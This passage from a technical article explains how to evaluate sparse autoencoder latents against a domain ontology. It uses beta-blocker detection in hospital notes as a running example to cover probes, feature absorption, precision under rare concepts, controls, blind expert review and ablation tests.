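The ontology can also show how general a latent is. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) takes the image classes on which a latent fires and finds their lowest common ancestor in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. It then computes the share of that ancestor's classes that the latent covers. If a latent fires on atenolol, metoprolol and propranolol, the ancestor is "beta-blocker", and the share is 0.2 if the list contains 15 beta-blockers. A single error can distort the measure. If the latent also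 fires on one statin, the share falls sharply because the ancestor becomes the much broader "cardiovascular drug". A latent that fires on only one class always scores 1, the maximum.

### Labels and near misses

The labels should mark the tokens of each drug name, so that a latent gets no credit for firing elsewhere in the passage. The negatives matter just as much. Random text contains few drugs, and almost any latent for medical writing would look precise on it. Near misses test particular mistakes:

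| Text | Beta-blocker? | Latent that would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "carvedilol", "Tenormin" (a brand of atenolol) | Yes | One that fires only on the ending "-olol" |
| "stanozolol" (an anabolic steroid) | No | One that fires only on the ending "-olol" |
| "amlodipine" (another kind of blood pressure drug) | No | One for heart medicine in general |
| "beta-carotene" | No | One for the word "beta" |

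The researchers also have to define the concept before anyone labels a phrase like "allergic to atenolol". The phrase mentions a beta-blocker, but the patient presumably doesn't take one. Whether the patient takes one matters more to the emergency department.

A dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives is good for training a probe, but it makes precision look far too high when the concept is rare in real text. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of beta-blocker tokens and 1% of all others. On 100 tokens of each kind, it fires correctly on 90 and falsely on one, for a precision of 0.99. If only one token in 1,000 of a hospital's notes is a beta-blocker token, 100,000 tokens include 100 beta-blocker tokens and 99,900 others. The latent then fires correctly on 90 and falsely on about 999, so its precision is 0.08.

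*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports the same problem with descriptions of letter latents. On a balanced sample, the broad description "contains the letter" had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for "starts with the letter". On the whole vocabulary, no description scored above 0.65. The researchers should therefore use a sample of ordinary notes as well as the near misses, and report precision on each separately.

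Estimating recall for a rare drug takes more labelled mentions than one might expect. If a latent fires on 36 of 40 mentions of atenolol, its estimated recall is 0.90, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.96. The estimate would be even less certain if all 40 mentions came from the same patient's notes.

### Checking that the model represents the concept

Researchers should train a linear probe for each concept on the raw activations, test it on held-out text, and set aside any concept whose probe fails.

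A probe for a drug class, such as beta-blockers, also has to work on drugs it wasn't trained on. Otherwise it can learn a list of names without using anything the drugs have in common. Holding out words is easy in the first-letter test, because thousands of words start with S. A hospital's notes may mention only ten beta-blockers, so researchers would have to train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each drug.

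A probe can classify a word correctly even when the model represents the concept weakly. The letter latents in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* missed many Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly, yet only 6 of 243 misses for one prefix and 1 of 84 for another counted as absorption. The model encoded the first letters of these words weakly. The same could happen with foreign brand names, so it is worth recording both whether the probe is right and how strongly the activation points along the probe's direction.

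### Separate data for choosing and scoring

The best of 65,000 latents will look good partly by luck, especially on a rare drug. The researchers therefore need three separate sets of notes for training the probes, choosing latents and their thresholds, and scoring the chosen latents. Grandien and colleagues use a similar split to test hierarchies in image models, building each hierarchy on 500,000 images and evaluating it on another 500,000. The SAE saw neither set in training.

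All the notes from one patient should go into the same set, because hospital staff copy text from one note to the next. The rule for choosing latents should match their intended use. The hospital wants to detect single tokens, so it should choose the latent with the highest token-level F1 on the second set. Comparing passage averages could favour a latent for clinical writing in general.

### Four results instead of one

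Coverage, precision, recall and absorption measure different failures, and averaging them would hide which failure occurred. Coverage measures how many concepts on the list have an adequate latent. Precision and recall describe the latent that the hospital would use for one concept. Absorption helps explain low recall.

A coverage count depends heavily on the rule for an adequate latent. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses

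$$\text{UCov}_\tau = \left|\left\{c : \max_j \text{AUROC}^{\pm}(z_j;\, c) \ge \tau\right\}\right|$$

This counts the concepts c for which at least one latent z_j has an AUC of τ or more. The ± means a latent can also count by firing less when the concept is present. On vectors from AlphaEarth, a model of the Earth's surface, the plain vector covered 151 of 159 classes at τ = 0.60 without an SAE. Principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, covered 153. The SAEs covered 111 to 146.

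One reason is that a single position in the plain vector can count for many classes. If each position counted only for its best class, a vector of 100 numbers could cover at most 100 classes, while an SAE with 1,024 latents could cover up to 1,024. The study rejects this rule because it gives the SAEs an artificial advantage. But a position that weakly tracks 20 classes is of little use to someone reading a dictionary, and an AUC of 0.60 is a low threshold. The hospital should use the same rule for every method, set a threshold high enough for its purpose, and report how many concepts share each latent.

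### The beta-blocker absorption test

The researchers adapt the first-letter test by replacing the letter probe with a beta-blocker probe. For each mention in the scoring set, they compare the activation's projection onto the probe (P) with the contributions of the main latents (M) and the other latents (A). The score is still A / (A + M), but it is now 0 if A is less than 20% of P, so that small accidental overlaps don't count.

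| Drug | Mentions | P | M | A | Absorption score | Main latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol | 500 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | Always |
| Bisoprolol | 250 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | Always |
| Propranolol | 190 | 10 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 | Always |
| Atenolol | 60 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | Never |

The average absorption over the 1,000 mentions is 0.06, which SAEBench would report as 0.94. Recall is also 0.94. Both figures are high even though the latent misses every patient on atenolol. If each drug counts equally, absorption rises to 0.25 and recall falls to 0.75. The hospital's pass mark applies to each drug, so this latent fails. The letter test is less prone to this problem because it counts each vocabulary token once, while running text repeats the common drugs hundreds of times.

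The next step is to see which latents make up the 9. If a single latent for atenolol supplies most of it, the hospital can fix the gap by monitoring both latents. But the 9 may be spread across many latents. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of them to account for half the absorbed tokens.

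A latent can also weaken without switching off. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and they measure three things for a parent latent p and its children:

- Activation implication is how often p fires when a given child fires.
- Activation dominance is how often p fires at least as strongly as the child, when both fire.
- Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the strength of p and that of its strongest child, when at least one child fires.

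Suppose the atenolol latent fires at 4, 7 and 10 in three notes, and the beta-blocker latent fires at 5, 3 and 1. Implication is perfect because the beta-blocker latent fires whenever the atenolol latent does. But the correlation is −1, and a threshold of 2 on the beta-blocker latent would miss the third note, which has the clearest mention. In Grandien and colleagues' image SAEs, Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but not soft absorption. Dominance is the hardest of the three to interpret, because two latents may fire on different scales. The latent that absorbed "short" fired about five times as strongly as the latent for S.

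The researchers can repeat the test one level up, with a probe for "drug", and record the drug latent's recall on each class and each drug.

### Where the drug test can fail

The extra level causes a problem that doesn't arise with letters. A drug latent should fire on atenolol, and its direction will probably overlap with the beta-blocker probe's. If the latent fires at 10 and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the probe, it adds 3 to A. If the main latent contributes 7, the absorption score is 0.3, even though both latents fired correctly. Training the probe to separate beta-blockers from other drugs, instead of from all text, should remove most of the overlap. The researchers can also leave latents for broader concepts out of A.

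Drug names often span several tokens. If "atenolol" is split into "aten" and "olol", the model can't identify the drug at the first token, and at the second it might rely on the ending alone. Researchers can use the probe to find the token where the information is strongest. They should choose this position using the same data they use to select latents, then keep it the same for every SAE.

A term's meaning can also depend on context. In a study of river pollution, "atenolol" is a chemical in the water, and the model may not need to represent how it acts on the heart. The probe should exclude most such cases, as long as its training notes include the same kinds of text as the test.

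Drugs in the same class also tend to appear in similar contexts. Patients on beta-blockers often have high blood pressure and take aspirin, so a probe for "beta-blocker" might learn "heart patient" instead, and latents for blood pressure would then seem to absorb "beta-blocker". Replacing "atenolol 50 mg" with "amlodipine 5 mg" in otherwise identical sentences controls for this, though the edited notes may contain combinations that no doctor would write. Researchers should therefore run the evaluation on both the original and the edited notes.

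A low score for the parent latent doesn't prove absorption either. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed were absorbed. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired only where the parent fired, as a child latent would. One that absorbed many S words fired on "st" anywhere in a token, and 44% of its tokens didn't start with S. For beta-blockers, the equivalent would be a latent for "-olol" that also fires on the steroid stanozolol. A search only for latents named after beta-blockers would miss it.

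The model's own hierarchy may differ from ATC's. In the same study, latents for lists such as weekdays and months fell outside the latent for their group, such as "time", in 60% of the pairs, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group. The hospital still needs to know that its latent misses atenolol, but it shouldn't conclude that a better SAE would have followed ATC's hierarchy.

### Controls

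Each control gives the score that a simpler explanation would produce, so researchers should run the whole procedure on every control, including the choice of latents.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Raw neurons and principal components | The model's own activations are just as readable |
| Ordinary linear probe | The concept is easy to detect, and the SAE has lost information |
| Untrained dictionary with the same width and L0 | With enough latents, one will match by chance |
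| General-purpose SAE with the same width and L0 | Specialised training data made no difference |
| Shifted labels | The match comes from the length and frequency of the labelled stretches |
| Arbitrary classes of drugs | Any group of names would score as well |
| Several SAE training seeds | The latent is an accident of one training run |

The researchers could form an arbitrary class by grouping four unrelated drugs that appear as often as the four beta-blockers. A latent should score much better on the real class than on the arbitrary one. Chanin uses a related control in synthetic data, testing SAEs on features they are too small to have learned.

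One set of shifted labels isn't enough to estimate chance. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) repeats a shuffled-label control 100 times and compares the real result with the distribution of shuffled results. With 100 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 200 concepts are tested, about two would reach that level by chance, so a long list of concepts needs more repetitions or a stricter cut-off.

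The same study trains five SAEs and measures how much their top features overlap. If two runs each give ten top features and share six, the overlap is 6 of 14 distinct features, or 0.43. The hospital would learn more by finding the beta-blocker latent again in each run and comparing recall on atenolol, since different latents may make the same mistake.

An SAE's L0 depends on the text it is run on. An SAE with an L0 of 60 on web pages might have an L0 of 90 on hospital notes, so the researchers should match L0 on the notes. They should do this at several values between 20 and 200, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend.

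### Filtering a dictionary for a field

Everything described so far starts from a list of concepts. To find relevant latents that aren't on any list, the researchers first have to reduce a dictionary of 65,000 latents to a number they can inspect.

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) shortlisted SAE latents relevant to biology. They ran a biology textbook through two Gemma Scope SAEs of about 65,000 latents each, and compared the results with those for world history and geology textbooks to filter out latents for textbook writing in general. They ranked latents by how much more often they fired on biology than on the other subjects, and by whether they fired mainly in particular chapters or sections. This gave a shortlist of 30,000 latents.

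The researchers then compiled each shortlisted latent's description with sentences from the biology book and the other two books. An automated judge used this evidence to assess whether the concept was visible in the sentences, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it fit biology better than the comparison text.

To find latents for drugs, the best comparison text would be radiology reports from the same hospital, because web pages would leave thousands of latents for medical writing in general on the shortlist. Researchers also need to set the minimum activity level carefully, because dropping less active latents saves work but removes the rare concepts that a specialised evaluation most needs to examine. Winnicki and colleagues require a support rate of at least 0.05% in the target text, and then drop the least active fifth of the latents in each layer. If the rate counts sentences,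 a latent for a drug that appears in one sentence in 5,000 (0.02%) would fail the first filter.

### Coherence without labels

A score for whether a latent has one consistent meaning could help decide which of the remaining latents to inspect first. One existing method uses a separate model to measure how similar the inputs that activate a latent are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the score depends on which model is used. CLIP gave the highest scores throughout, apparently because it places all images close together. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3.

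Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses only the SAE. It treats a latent as active on an input when it exceeds its own average activation in the training data. For two inputs with sets of active latents B₁ and B₂, the similarity is

$$\frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cap B_2| + |B_1 \setminus B_2| + |B_2 \setminus B_1|}$$

The score for a latent is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of inputs on which it is active. If one note activates latents for beta-blockers, doses and blood pressure, and another activates those for beta-blockers, doses and chest pain, they share two of the four latents, so their similarity is 0.5.

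Filus and Pokuciński tested the score only on images, and it might mislead on text. For example, doctors prescribe beta-blockers for high blood pressure, migraine, tremor and glaucoma, so a perfect beta-blocker latent would fire in very different notes and get a low score, while a latent for the standard paragraph at the end of every discharge letter would get a high one. It is probably safer to use the score to order latents for review than to reject them.

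### Blind review and causal tests

Experts should then review a random sample of the latents. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) offers a good template. It samples 1,000 latents from each complete dictionary. For each latent, a judge reads ten passages on which it fires strongly, each from a different held-out document. The judge doesn't know which method produced the latent or how strongly it fired. A latent passes if one concept explains at least six of the ten passages and no rule about wording or formatting also explains them.

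Latents that fail still count in the total. If pharmacists review 100 latents, find no pattern in 40, and pass 45 of the other 60, the pass rate is 45%, not 75%. The hospital could improve on the template by including weak activations and near misses. A latent for heart medicine may fire most strongly on beta-blockers, so reviewers who see only its strongest activations could mistake it for a beta-blocker latent. The hospital should also mix in latents from an untrained dictionary to see how often pharmacists find a pattern where there is none.

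A readable latent may still have no effect on the model. Filus and Pokuciński remove the latents most relevant to a class and measure how much a linear probe's accuracy falls. Because the probe reads the SAE's latents directly, this doesn't test whether the original model uses them.

The hospital could test that with a fact that follows from the drug class. Beta-blockers can be dangerous for people with asthma, and a good model should warn about this. The researchers would zero the beta-blocker latent, keep the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and check whether the warning becomes less likely while the model still recognises the drug as a medicine. As a control, they would zero random latents of similar strength. In the example above, zeroing the beta-blocker latent should weaken the warning for metoprolol but not for atenolol, where that latent was already inactive. If zeroing the atenolol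 latent then weakens the warning, the model depends on that latent in place of the beta-blocker one.

### Do generic and domain tests rank SAEs alike?

Building all this is worthwhile for choosing an SAE only if the generic tests would choose a different one. To find out, the researchers can compare the two rankings at a fixed width and L0, after averaging each design's scores over at least three training seeds. The rank correlation is

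$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a design's two ranks and n is the number of designs. The seeds matter because, on nine of the scores in Chanin's audit, each of three training seeds picked a different winner among four similar SAEs.

Rankings on two tests can be highly correlated even when the best design differs between them. Suppose eight designs keep the same order on both tests, except that the winner of the generic test comes fourth on the drug test. The three designs that overtake it each move up one place, so the sum of d² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and ρ is 0.86. If the generic winner scores 0.68 on the drug test and the best design scores 0.80, choosing by the generic test gives a drug-test score 0.12 lower than the best available.

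The researchers should therefore report this loss alongside the correlation, and check that it exceeds the smallest difference that is reliable for averages over that many seeds. To see how much the results depend on the choice of drugs, they can resample the list of concepts and repeat the calculation. Comparing the rankings from two random halves of the drug concepts would show how much rankings disagree even when the subject stays the same.

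### What it costs

Computation is a small part of the effort. Karvonen and colleagues timed SAEBench on one consumer graphics card with SAEs of about 16,000 latents. The absorption test took 26 minutes per SAE after 33 minutes of preparation, and the whole suite took 110 minutes, including 45 for RAVEL.

Expert time costs much more. Forty concepts, each with 100 positive examples and 200 near misses, make 12,000 items to label. At 15 seconds each, this takes 50 hours, and having a second expert label a fifth of them adds 10. The blind review adds another 20 if two pharmacists each spend three minutes on each of 200 latents. A program can find most drug names by matching the text against a list, which leaves the experts to handle brand names, misspellings and cases like "allergic to atenolol". Labelling diagnoses would take longer, because doctors often describe a disease without naming it.

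The labels are reusable, so the cost per SAE falls as more groups share them. But if developers tune their SAEs to a public list of concepts, the scores will rise faster than the quality of the dictionaries. Whoever maintains the test should keep some of the concepts private and replace them from time to time.

### Rewarding what experts already know

An ontology records one way of dividing up a field. Suppose an SAE has a latent for drugs that slow the pulse. It fires on beta-blockers, but also on digoxin and verapamil, which ATC puts in other classes. It therefore has poor precision as a beta-blocker latent, and an SAE that follows ATC more closely would score higher on the test. But it may be the best latent in the dictionary for an emergency department worried that a drug is masking a fast pulse.

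This latent might get proper credit under a second ontology based on side effects, but no ontology will contain a grouping that nobody has thought of. A concept list would probably have left out the pattern that radiologists found in I76, the latent from CT scans that predicted sepsis. The hospital should therefore reserve some of its experts' time for latents that match nothing on the list, and report those results separately so that an SAE isn't penalised for containing something new.
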